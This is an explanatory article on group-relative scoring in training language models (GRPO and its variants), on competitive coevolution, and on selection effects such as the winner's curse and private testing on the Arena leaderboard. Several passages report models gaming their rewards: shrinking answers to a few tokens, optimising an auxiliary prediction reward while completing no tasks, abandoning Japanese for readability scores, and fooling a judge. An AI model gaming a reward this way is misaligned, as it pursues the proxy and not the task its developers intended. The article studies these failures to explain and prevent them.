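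*Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) analyses teams whose members might sabotage one another to get better terms from the owner. If the owner commits to paying everyone the same, even if their abilities and contributions differ, members no longer have this motive. The owner benefits from the reduction in sabotage, and under plausible conditions some people gain without anyone losing.

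## Relative scoring in the training of language models

Developers who fine-tune language models often reward an answer for beating other answers. The most common method is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A training program samples several answers to one prompt from the same model, and a judge or a set of rules gives each answer a reward r. The program then calculates each answer's *advantage*:

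Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If one answer out of five is right, it gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5. If four are right, each right answer gets only +0.5. Comparing answers to the same prompt adjusts for its difficulty, much as subtracting another class's average adjusted for a hard exam.

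The competitors in GRPO are answers sampled from one model, and they cannot plan to win, sabotage each other or make deals. Experiments with GRPO therefore test the effects of calculating scores relative to a group, but not the effects of strategic rivalry.

Subtracting the group mean is usually harmless. If each answer's reward depends only on that answer, the subtraction makes training less noisy without changing its average direction, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The same reasoning applies to an agent that maximises its margin over a rival whose score it cannot affect.

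Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can do more damage, because it scales small differences up to the same size as large ones. GRPO can then reward a trivial lead as much as a large one, as a prize for first place does.

### When every answer is wrong

In an *all-fail group*, none of the sampled answers solves the task. If every wrong answer earns 0, all the advantages in the group are zero and the model learns nothing from it. Hard problems produce many such groups, so developers often add a graded reward that scores some wrong answers higher than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends graded rewards but warns that a model can increase its reward without getting closer to the right answer. In one of the guide's runs, the reward held at 0.50 while accuracy fell.

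Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, studied a penalty for length:

r = outcome − 0.3 × min(length/512, 1)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and length is the number of characters. The penalty looks safe because every right answer scores at least 0.7 and no wrong answer scores more than 0. The table shows what GRPO does with five wrong answers of different lengths.

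| Length | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | −0.30 | −0.125 | −1.4 |
| 405 | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.7 |
| 299 | −0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| 192 | −0.11 | +0.06 | +0.7 |
| 85 | −0.05 | +0.125 | +1.4 |

The standard deviation of these rewards is only about 0.09, so dividing by it makes the advantages large. The shortest wrong answer gets slightly more reinforcement than the roughly +1.2 that each right answer would get in a group with two right answers out of five, although nothing in its own group shows how to solve the problem. Yu calls such advantages *phantom advantages*.

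Yu measured the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each run lasted 40 steps, with five answers per problem. Some runs used *outcome-based filtering*, which leaves out every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. Others left out only the groups whose rewards were all equal, or left out nothing. Before training, the model solved about 71.5% of the test problems.

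| Groups left out | Division by standard deviation | Final accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.080 | 4 |
| All rewards equal | Yes | 0.040 | 4 |
| All right or all wrong | Yes | 0.754 | 4 |
| None | No | 0.718 | 1 |
| All rewards equal | No | 0.747 | 1 |
| All right or all wrong | No | 0.738 | 1 |

In the runs that collapsed, answers shrank to between about 3 and 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves almost no room for a solution. Leaving out groups whose answers all earned the same reward did not help, because wrong answers of different lengths rarely earn equal rewards. While training was still healthy, this filter removed about 2 of every 32 groups, whereas outcome-based filtering removed 16 to 24.

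The reward formula alone does not explain the collapse. At the model's starting accuracy, its average reward on the test problems was at least 0.715 − 0.3 = 0.415. At an accuracy of 0.04, it was at most 0.04. The model's proxy score therefore fell along with its accuracy, whereas in ordinary gaming the proxy score rises. Giving up can raise the average reward only on problems that the model solves less than 30% of the time. GRPO pushed the model towards short answers much harder than the reward justified.

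Runs without the division support this explanation. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant proposed by Zichen Liu and colleagues in 2025 that subtracts the mean but does not divide. An all-fail group still favours short answers under Dr. GRPO, but its advantages reach only about 0.12, compared with about 0.7 in a group with both right and wrong answers. The result recurred with a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems. Without outcome-based filtering, ordinary GRPO reduced the model's accuracy to zero, while Dr. GRPO raised it from about 0.52 to 0.675 with no filter and to 0.639 with the equal-rewards filter. Each of these figures comes from one run.

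The damage done by phantom advantages depends on the behaviour they reward. Yu also tried favouring the longest wrong answers, and wrong answers in the expected format. All six runs, including those without outcome-based filtering, ended with accuracy between 0.736 and 0.769. A padded or neatly formatted answer can still contain a solution, unlike an answer of three tokens. These results do not show that such rewards are safe in general, because each combination of shortcut and filter was run only once, for only 40 training steps.

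The danger also depends on how hard the problems are for the model. The larger model already solved 91% of the school problems, and at most one group in 32 was all-fail, so the penalty could rarely do harm. Developers are more likely to add graded rewards when a model solves few problems, which is also when all-fail groups are common.

The mistake can be easy to miss. In a widely used training program, Yu changed only the setting that determines which groups to replace with new ones. Final accuracy was 0.763 when the choice was based on correctness and 0.160 when it was based on the full reward, with one run each. The program gave no warning in either case.

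### Why a smaller bonus does not help

A developer who suspects that an extra reward is doing harm might reduce it. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows why this may have no effect. Suppose all the attempts in a group fail and earn the same task reward C, and attempt i also earns an extra reward of λsᵢ, where λ is the coefficient that sets the size of the extra reward. If the sᵢ have mean s̄ and standard deviation σ, the advantage is

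(C + λsᵢ − C − λs̄) / (λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

The coefficient λ cancels. In Yu's example, reducing the maximum penalty from 0.3 to 0.03 would make every reward and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the shortest wrong answer would still get +1.4. The cancellation holds as long as the extra reward accounts for most of the differences within the group. If λ is so small that other differences dominate, the extra reward loses its influence.

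Wang tested this with language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agents earned a large reward for completing a task and a small one for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. After training, they predicted their surroundings perfectly but completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to a similar case, the old puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just stay in a dark room.

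For values of λ from 0.01 to 0.1, the largest advantages in all-fail groups stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend. They are larger than in Yu's example because the program compared up to 200 individual steps at once, so one step could lie much further from the average. The final success rate was always 0% or 1%.

The next table shows success rates with a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six checks in one run of each kind.

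| Extra reward | Treatment of the group | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary GRPO | 49.5% |
| For predictions | Ordinary GRPO | 1.0% |
| For predictions | No division | 51.6% |
| None | No division | 52.6% |
| For predictions | All-fail groups left out | 39.6% |
| Random | Ordinary GRPO | 23.4% |

Removing only the division brought success back to the level of the first row, but the prediction reward then made no measurable difference. Removing the all-fail groups helped less than in Yu's experiments. It discarded between 23% and 77% of the data at each step, and Wang suspects that groups with some successes also contributed to the harmful pressure.

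The random reward varied as much as the prediction reward, but the agents could not influence it. It cut their success by more than half but did not cause a total collapse. Amplified noise is therefore harmful in itself, but an amplified reward that agents can learn to collect does more harm.

A developer who notices the problem late may be unable to repair it. In one run, Wang switched off the division 70 steps after the success rate had reached zero, and the rate was still zero at all eleven later checks. The agents were no longer completing any tasks, so the task reward gave them nothing to learn from.

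### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Even without the division, subtracting the mean can change what the model learns when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as it does when a developer rewards variety. Suppose a group has two answers, each with a quality of 0.8, and the developer triples their rewards if they differ. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. The model should learn to prefer different answers, but subtracting the mean gives every answer an advantage of zero in both cases.

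Gao and colleagues derive the general rule. With K answers in a group, training with the mean subtracted acts on each answer as if its payoff were

own reward − (total reward of the other answers) / (K − 1)

An answer gains credit by lowering the rewards of the others, which is spite in the sense used earlier. Gao and colleagues cite Schaffer's work on small populations as a parallel. If the developer wants the best group of answers, the second term should have a plus sign and no division by K − 1. Gao and colleagues call the corrected method Team-GRPO, and it credits each answer with what that answer adds to the group's average reward.

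They tested it by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of public opinion in different countries. An answer scored higher if it was popular among the people surveyed, and lower if the other sampled answer was the same. The table shows the error on new questions, measured as the squared distance between the model's distribution of answers and the public's.

| How the program credits each answer | Error |
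|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.197 |
| Own reward compared with the other answer's (GRPO) | 0.491 |
| Own reward only | 0.131 |
| Contribution to the group (Team-GRPO) | 0.081 |

The penalty for repetition is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the program compares them. Only the reward for popularity remains, and the GRPO model gave the majority view as almost everyone's answer. This comes close to the test proposed earlier, because the reward rule stays the same and only the comparison changes. Training moved the model closer to public opinion when it credited each answer with its own reward, but further away when it credited each answer for beating the other.

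With four or eight answers per question, GRPO's error fell to about 0.18, still more than twice that of Team-GRPO. Larger groups weaken the spiteful term, since K − 1 grows, but the term still has the wrong sign. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference; the error with two answers was 0.508.

In a test of open-ended writing and questions, the harm from GRPO was a loss of variety, which can't be detected from any single answer. Over three runs with two answers per prompt, GRPO raised the average quality of one answer from 7.58 to 9.04, but the number of distinct answers among ten fell from 4.33 to 2.65. When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, a GRPO model gave 23 in seven out of ten answers.

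### The case for ranking answers

Some researchers respond to the same problem by making the scoring more explicitly relative. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on tasks without a single right answer, such as planning a trip. As the agents improved, a judge that rated each plan separately gave nearly all the plans similar scores, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. Its repeated ratings of the same plan varied about as much as its ratings of different plans. GRPO's division then amplified the judge's random errors.

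ArenaRL instead asks the judge to compare two plans at a time, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second. Comparing every pair among 16 plans would take 120 comparisons. ArenaRL first compares 15 of them with a reference plan to get a rough order, then uses that order to set up a knockout tournament in which the strongest plans do not meet early. This takes about 30 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained this way did better than GRPO-trained agents at travel planning, research and writing.

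Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, make a similar case for image generation. They trained an image model with eight images per prompt and found that its scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated, depending on which scoring model they used. They blame an *illusory advantage*, in which the division exaggerated small gaps between the scores of images in a group. Their method replaces each image's score with its *win rate*, the share of the other images it beats in pairwise comparisons.

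Wang and colleagues argue that win rates solve the problem because they are spread between 0 and 1, but Pref-GRPO still divides them by their standard deviation. If the program ranked Yu's five wrong answers by reward, their win rates would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their advantages would again run from −1.4 to +1.4. Ranking therefore cannot remove phantom advantages from an all-fail group, though it can limit the effect of an outlier. A judge may also find it easier to pick the better of two similar images than to score each one exactly.

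Pref-GRPO's own results suggest that the better judge matters more. The table shows scores on a test of how well images match their prompts.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.30 |
| Scores from a model that rates one image at a time | 63.62 |
| The same scores converted into win rates | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a model that compares two images | 69.46 |

Converting the scores into win rates added 0.70 points, and changing the judge added another 5.14. The conversion alone also greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, so ranking helped somewhat. Even when Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, the final score was 67.92.

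ArenaRL and Pref-GRPO show that the way a judge compares answers matters, but they don't test relative scoring against absolute scoring, because the GRPO runs they improve on already use relative scoring. Pairwise judging does not always help. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to fool a judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions.

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) uses rankings to learn from groups of answers that GRPO learns nothing from because all their rewards are equal. It reports good results even with small groups, where equal rewards are common. It also ranks only the correct answers by length, so wrong answers gain nothing from being short.

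*ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that normalising within the group prevents reward hacking (another name for gaming the reward). The proof is that the model can't gain an unlimited total, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero and have a variance of 1. This is true, but a wrong answer can still get credit. The advantages in Yu's all-fail group also add up to zero and have a variance of 1, and training on them led a model to stop solving problems. The experiments in *ERPO* show improved accuracy in mathematics, from 19.4% to 20.7% on average for the largest model, but do not measure reward hacking.

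### Choosing a remedy

Outcome-based filtering is the best-tested protection against phantom advantages, but it needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It can tolerate some errors in those verdicts. When Yu reversed a random 15% of them, the filtered run still reached an accuracy of 0.756, after correction for the false verdicts.

Developers can also give the extra reward only to correct answers, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proposes. In its analysis, a length penalty on wrong answers steadily shortens them in groups that mix right and wrong answers, and causes sudden instability in groups where every answer is wrong. Restricting the reward to correct answers removes both effects, but it can create a problem on easy prompts. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the model Metis-1.6, describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer of at most the median length, 0.5 for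 a longer correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 12 of 16 answers are correct and half of those are long, the average reward is 0.56. Every long correct answer then scores below average, so training makes it less likely, however sound its reasoning. Dropping the division would not prevent this, because subtracting the mean already makes the advantage negative. The report's method instead raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero.

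When a developer combines several rewards, the one that varies most has the most influence. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. Readability varied more, and one model learned to raise it by avoiding difficult Japanese words until it wrote no Japanese. The paper's method normalises each score separately before adding them, which gives them similar influence. For that model, a separate judge preferred the MO-GRPO translations to those of the untrained model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO and 42.6% for Dr. GRPO.

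However, giving the rewards equal influence is a mistake if one of them is supposed to be minor. The next table shows the results of both methods with Yu's length penalty, in a group where the two longest answers are correct.

| Answer | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 512 characters | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Right, 405 characters | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, 299 characters | −1.0 | −0.8 |
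| Wrong, 192 characters | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, 85 characters | −0.7 | +0.6 |

GRPO favours both right answers because a right answer earns much more than a short one. MO-GRPO gives the most credit to the shortest wrong answer, so this remedy for translation would introduce phantom advantages into groups that ordinary GRPO handles well. In ALFWorld, Wang tried a version of separate normalisation that limited the influence of the prediction reward. The agents did not collapse, but they succeeded only 31.2% of the time, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward.

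Tasks such as giving medical advice often have no simple outcome to filter on, so training relies on a judge, and a mistake about one answer affects the whole group. Suppose five answers all deserve 0 but the judge gives one of them 1. GRPO gives that answer +2 and each of the others −0.5. If the developer later detects the mistake and cancels the +2, the other four still have −0.5, because the false reward raised the mean. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses every answer twice and reduces the weight of answers on which the two scores disagree before averaging the group. In the paper's experiment on medical reasoning, the score from an independent judge rose from 0.271 to 0.317, and the gap between the training judge's score and the independent judge's fell from 0.294 to 0.232. The method roughly doubles the amount of judging, and it can detect an error only if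 the two assessments don't share it.

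## Populations scored only against one another

Developers can also train agents without a judge or a test by having them play one another. In *competitive coevolution*, a program scores each strategy in a population by its results against the others, or against a second population. It copies the more successful strategies with small random changes, then repeats the process. In *self-play*, an agent learns from games against current or earlier copies of itself, as KataGo did. The opponents improve along with the agent, so it does not run out of challenges as it might with a fixed test. But because the agent is scored against these opponents, the measure also changes from one generation to the next.

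Researchers in this field distinguish *subjective fitness*, an agent's results against the opponents it happens to meet, from *objective fitness*, its quality on a fixed standard. Subjective fitness is the proxy, and objective fitness stands for the true objective. Richter (2015), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, relates the two for a game that the better player always wins. If a player of quality f meets μ opponents,

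subjective fitness = (number of opponents with quality below f) / μ

A player of quality 60 that meets opponents of 50, 55 and 70 has a subjective fitness of 2/3. If it later meets opponents of 65, 75 and 80, its subjective fitness falls to 0, although it plays as well as before. If all four original players get worse by 20 points, its subjective fitness stays at 2/3, so the scores don't reflect the decline.

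### Watson and Pollack's number games

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) devised three games simple enough for an observer to see both kinds of fitness at once. Noble describes their set-up and results in a university lecture, *Co-evolutionary Design II*.

In the simplest version, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 players evolve side by side. When each player met 15 members of the other population, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each met only one, the populations periodically *disengaged*, meaning that results stopped distinguishing better players from worse ones. For example, if every opponent is above 70, players of 40 and 45 both lose every time, so selection cannot favour the 45. For the same reason, a language model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn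 0.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, made disengagement more likely by giving one population an advantage. Each ordinary player was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones won. Each favoured player had two strings and was credited with a one at every position where either string had a one. With random strings, ordinary players would have about 50 ones and favoured players about 75. In a typical run, both populations improved quickly at first. Then, from about generation 75 to 450, they disengaged and drifted back towards 50 and 75.

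To prevent disengagement, Cartlidge and Bullock gave favoured players the highest reward when their opponents won a quarter of the contests. The populations then stayed engaged and both reached a higher standard, including the favoured players, whom the new rule discouraged from winning every contest. When favoured players had three strings, ordinary scoring led to immediate and permanent disengagement, but this never happened with the moderated reward. Rewarding agents for beating rivals as often as possible can therefore produce worse agents than rewarding them for close contests.

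In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each player has ten numbers and should make all of them high, but the number on which two players differ most decides the contest. In a three-number version, a player with (8, 2, 2) beats one with (3, 5, 5) because the largest difference is in the first number, even though the winner's total is 12 and the loser's is 13. In the experiments, players specialised in a few numbers at a time, and no all-round player evolved. Numbers that rarely decide a contest face little selection, so they can decay without affecting a player's results.

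### Winning every match and returning to the start

The remaining game compares two players on the number where they are *closest*. This rule can produce cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, where a population of rock players gives way to paper, then scissors, then rock again. The table shows how a champion with two numbers changes through such a cycle. The cycle is an example for this game from Funes and Pujals's *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, with 3 added to every number.

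| Champion | Challenger | Deciding number | Total of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | (2, 5) | Second: 5 beats 4 | Falls from 9 to 7 |
| (2, 5) | (3, 3) | First: 3 beats 2 | Falls from 7 to 6 |
| (3, 3) | (5, 4) | Second: 4 beats 3 | Rises from 6 to 9 |

Each challenger beats the current champion, yet after three changes the population is back where it began. The first two changes are mistaken because they win the match but lower the total. Unlike the spite described earlier, they do not require any agent to harm a rival. In Watson and Pollack's ten-number version, this kind of selection could lower objective fitness, and Noble notes that random drift was not the cause.

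But cycles do not always prevent progress. Funes and Pujals studied a procedure that makes a random change to a single champion and keeps the change if the new version beats the old one. They proved that in the two-number game above, the champion improves at a steady average speed. Half the winning changes lower the total, but the gains are on average about 2.4 times as large as the losses. The proof assumes that the numbers have no upper limit and that changes in every direction are equally likely. In a bounded space, the same procedure can approach the best possible player without settling there, because improvements become harder to find near the limit.

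In other games, the champion wanders at random if the winning directions balance exactly. If the rules favour changes that win now but lead towards players that the original champion would beat, later champions become almost certain to lose to that original champion. Choosing the winner of a tournament among many changed versions can correct the second problem but not the first. Funes and Pujals point out that an exact balance would be extremely unlikely in a game chosen at random.

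### Settling far from the best

A population can stop short of the best strategy even when there are no cycles and the better competitor tends to win. Peng, Gerland and colleagues model DNA molecules that compete to bind to a protein in *Dynamics of Competitive Evolution on a Smooth Landscape*. In each generation, a fraction φ of the molecules stays bound, and the program copies these with random mutations. A molecule's objective fitness depends on r, the number of its L positions that differ from the protein's preferred sequence. The best molecule has r = 0.

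The population comes to rest at about

r = (ν − c) / γ, where c = √(2ν(1/φ − 1)/τ)

Here ν is the mutation rate per position times L, γ is 4/3 of the mutation rate per position, and τ is the generation time, which Peng and colleagues set at 2.77 to fit their simulations. The next table applies the formula to molecules with 170 positions. Random molecules of that length would average about 128 mismatches.

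| Molecules that survive each round | Mutation rate per position | Mismatches at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 86 |
| 50% | 1% | 44 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 10 |

With a mutation rate of 1%, the formula implies that the population can reach the best sequence only if fewer than about 30% of the molecules survive each round. In a simulation where 10% survived, the population settled close to that sequence.

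The population stops improving because harmful mutations become more common as it improves, while the reward for further improvement is limited. A molecule that binds far better than its rivals gets barely more copies than one that binds just well enough to survive. Peng and colleagues write that "being better is all-important, not being best". Stronger competition helps in this model because binding is itself what the experimenter wants. But mutation can also hold a population back under a fixed score, so the model does not show how much of the shortfall comes from relative scoring.

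### How far the two rankings disagree

Richter proposes two ways to measure how badly subjective fitness misrepresents objective fitness. The first follows one player through three successive rounds and checks whether both kinds of fitness put the rounds in the same order. In Richter's example, five players all play each other once per round, and objective fitness is a rating calculated as in chess. One player's rating rises from 1600 to 1630 and then 1642, while its wins fall from 4 to 3 and then 1. Selection based on wins would come to disfavor this player even though its rating was still rising. The second measure compares each player's rank by results with its rank by objective fitness within a single round.

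Both measures need a trustworthy estimate of objective fitness, which a chess rating only partly provides. Players gain rating points only from one another, so the average rating of the five players stays at 1600 however well or badly they all play. The measures can show that selection favours the wrong players, but with such ratings they cannot detect a decline across the whole population.

### Past opponents and fixed opponents

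One remedy is to keep an archive of past opponents. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes the *hall of fame* that Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in the 1990s. It stores the best opponent from each generation, and new players have to do well against these as well as against current rivals. In the cycle above, (3, 3) would beat the champion (2, 5) but lose to the archived (5, 4), so a rule requiring wins against both would reject it. The archive would not undo the first mistake, however, so the total would stay at 7 until a player that beats both, such as (6, 6), appeared.

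Archives also have drawbacks. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved robots to chase and evade one another, found that populations could cycle between strategies that each gave only a temporary advantage. Keeping ancestors as opponents reduced the problem, but as an archive grows, beating current opponents matters less relative to beating past ones. Funes and Pujals proved that an archive does not help in a perfectly balanced game, where the population wanders at random even if each new champion has to beat all of the last N champions.

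Narrow specialisation needs a different remedy. Rosin and Belew divided the points for beating an opponent among all the players who beat it, so rarer wins were worth more. Noble and Watson went further in poker and treated each opponent as a separate test. They kept a strategy unless another did at least as well against every opponent. This method did better than ordinary coevolution, although Casas considers the results unremarkable.

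A *reference panel* is a fixed set of opponents or tests that a designer uses to check progress but not for selection. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) used one in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* to track a population of language-model agents. The agents all ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and differed only in their prompts, the written instructions that set their negotiating style. Agents negotiated in pairs over how to divide three items, and each agent had its own private values for the items. An agent's score was the value of the items it got as a share of its value for all three, or zero if there was no deal.

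Let m(a, b) be the score that agent a gets against agent b. Chong and colleagues calculate

φ(a) = average of m(a, b) over rivals from the current population

θ(a) = average of m(a, b) over the reference panel

Only φ affected which agents survived. The panel consisted of six of the twelve original prompts. In each of 40 generations, the program created two prompts by merging existing ones with material from more successful rivals, and removed two, usually those with low φ. The table compares three ways of merging, with three runs of each.

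| How the program merged prompts | Average θ at the start | Average θ at the end | Runs that ended above the best original prompt | Average change from parent to child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole prompt | 0.66 | 0.738 | 0 of 3 | −0.001 |
| Added short rules based on a rival's replies | 0.65 | 0.850 | 3 of 3 | +0.028 |
| Pasted in a rival's replies | 0.65 | 0.835 | 3 of 3 | +0.011 |

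The first row shows why a rising average can mislead even on a fixed panel. If a population has two agents that score 0.5 and 0.8, replacing the weaker one with a copy of the stronger raises the average from 0.65 to 0.8 without creating a better agent. Chong and colleagues therefore count a run as successful only if its final average exceeds the best original prompt's score of 0.771. No run that used rewriting passed this test. The rewritten prompts did not inherit the behaviour of the successful rivals, and the average rose because weak prompts disappeared.

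The other two methods produced real gains on the panel, although the selected agents had competed only against one another. But by the last generation, five to ten of the twelve agents in each of these runs were copies of another agent. A population with so little variety is a narrow test of its members. The experiment covers one model and one task and has no comparison with agents trained on a fixed score, so it does not show that competition was the better training method.

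### When beating rivals does mean getting better

Relative scoring is most reliable when a game's rules define the true objective and the population contains enough good opponents. In Go, for example, the main risk is that success against current opponents does not carry over to others. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, proved that coevolution can overcome this risk for a class of two-player games that includes Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps. The algorithm finds an optimal strategy with high probability, and they bound how long this takes. For many games the bound grows fairly slowly with the number of possible positions, but a complicated game can have an enormous number of them.

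Competition can also find weaknesses that fixed tests miss. In 1990 Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. With randomly generated lists as tests, the best network for sixteen numbers needed 64 comparisons. When the lists also evolved, and were rewarded for making networks fail, the best network needed 61, only one more than the best design then known. An observer can check a network's correctness and length directly, so the gain does not depend on the population's own scores. But Casas criticises Hillis for presenting few measurements, so it is hard to tell how reliably the method worked.

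Cycles may be less common in practice than in theory. According to *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity* (Cebra and Strang, 2022), most real competitive systems are mainly hierarchical, partly because similar competitors tend to form a clear order. If so, a population whose members have become alike should cycle less. Watson and Pollack's closest-number game is an exception, because shrinking all the differences between its players leaves every result unchanged.

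Biologists have tested for cycles by pitting organisms against their ancestors. Over 20,000 generations, *E. coli* bacteria kept improving against their original ancestor, but more and more slowly. One possible explanation was that later generations had a larger advantage over their recent predecessors than comparisons with the original ancestor showed. De Visser and Lenski (2002), in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI. Rejection of non-transitive interactions*, ruled this out as the cause of the slowdown. In one laboratory population of yeast, however, a descendant after 1,000 generations beat a recent ancestor but lost to a distant one.

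Even a perfect hierarchy ranks agents only by what the contest rewards. In the negotiation experiment, an agent's score was only its own share of the value. The rise from 0.65 to 0.85 is a gain for a designer who wants a tough negotiator, but one who wants agreements that benefit both sides would also have to measure the opponents' scores, because some or all of the rise could have come at their expense.

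## Picking the top scorer from many rivals

A larger field of rivals can widen the proxy gap even if every entrant works as before, because there are more scores that luck could have raised. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law applied to a contest. Economists call it the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an oil field is likely to buy it.

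### How much a contest overrates its winner

Suppose each entrant's score is its true value plus an error. The two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the variation in scores comes from true value, so an entrant that scores *m* is worth *m*/2 on average. Scores have a standard deviation of √2. If a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, then

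winner's expected score = √2 × a(N)

winner's expected true value = a(N) / √2

| Entrants | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Proxy gap | True value of the best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap more than doubles between 10 and 1,000 entrants, but so does the value of the winner. A designer who expects the winner to be worth its score of 4.58 will be disappointed, but has still chosen better than in a smaller contest. A single developer who tests 1,000 versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest score gets the same figures, so the effect doesn't depend on rivalry.

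### When a higher score is a bad sign

More entrants can make the winner worse if very large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law, with density proportional to 1/x^β above some minimum. The theorem requires β > 3, so that the error has finite variance, and excludes β = 4 for technical reasons. As the designer becomes more selective, the average true value of the selected entrants first rises, then falls back towards 0.5, the average for an entrant picked at random.

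An extremely high score must come mostly from an enormous error, and a bad entrant is as likely to have one as a good entrant. Among entrants that score above a high threshold *m*, those with true value *g* have an average score of

m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

When β is 3.5 and the threshold is 3, worthless entrants that clear the threshold have an average score of 5, while perfect ones average 4.33. Within this group, entrants with higher scores therefore tend to be worse. The next table shows what happens to the winner with the same β and a smallest possible error of 0.1.

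| Entrants | Median winning score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 0.56 |

A contest with 10,000 entrants almost certainly includes a nearly perfect one, but picking its top scorer is only slightly better than picking at random.

The measure is an excellent guide to true value among the very top scorers if true value also follows a power law, with a thicker tail than the error's. But if the worst options have the most extreme errors, the expected true value of the top scorers can fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value.

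They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows. The designer's measure underestimated this shift, but its correlation with the true objective was still 0.8. Of 100,000 versions of the system, the one that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it and 986 on the true objective. The highest score any version achieved on the true objective was 56,539.

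A designer may not know which case applies, because they can learn little about rare, enormous errors from the scores of ordinary entrants. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the turning point in advance and should therefore limit how hard they optimise.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best-known contest between language models takes place on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one that leads by 10 points about 51%.

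In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested any in that period.

To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers work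 at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. The identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. Arena added that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

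The figures of 100 and 11 points differ mostly because they assume different amounts of variation in the versions' scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best of N versions scores a(N) × σ above the average. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a σ of about 65, while a gain of 11 points from 50 versions requires a σ of about 5. Luck alone still produces a σ of about 5 after several thousand votes. With that much luck, picking the best of Meta's 27 versions would have gained about 10 points. A gain of 100 points would have to come mainly from lasting differences in how much voters liked the versions.

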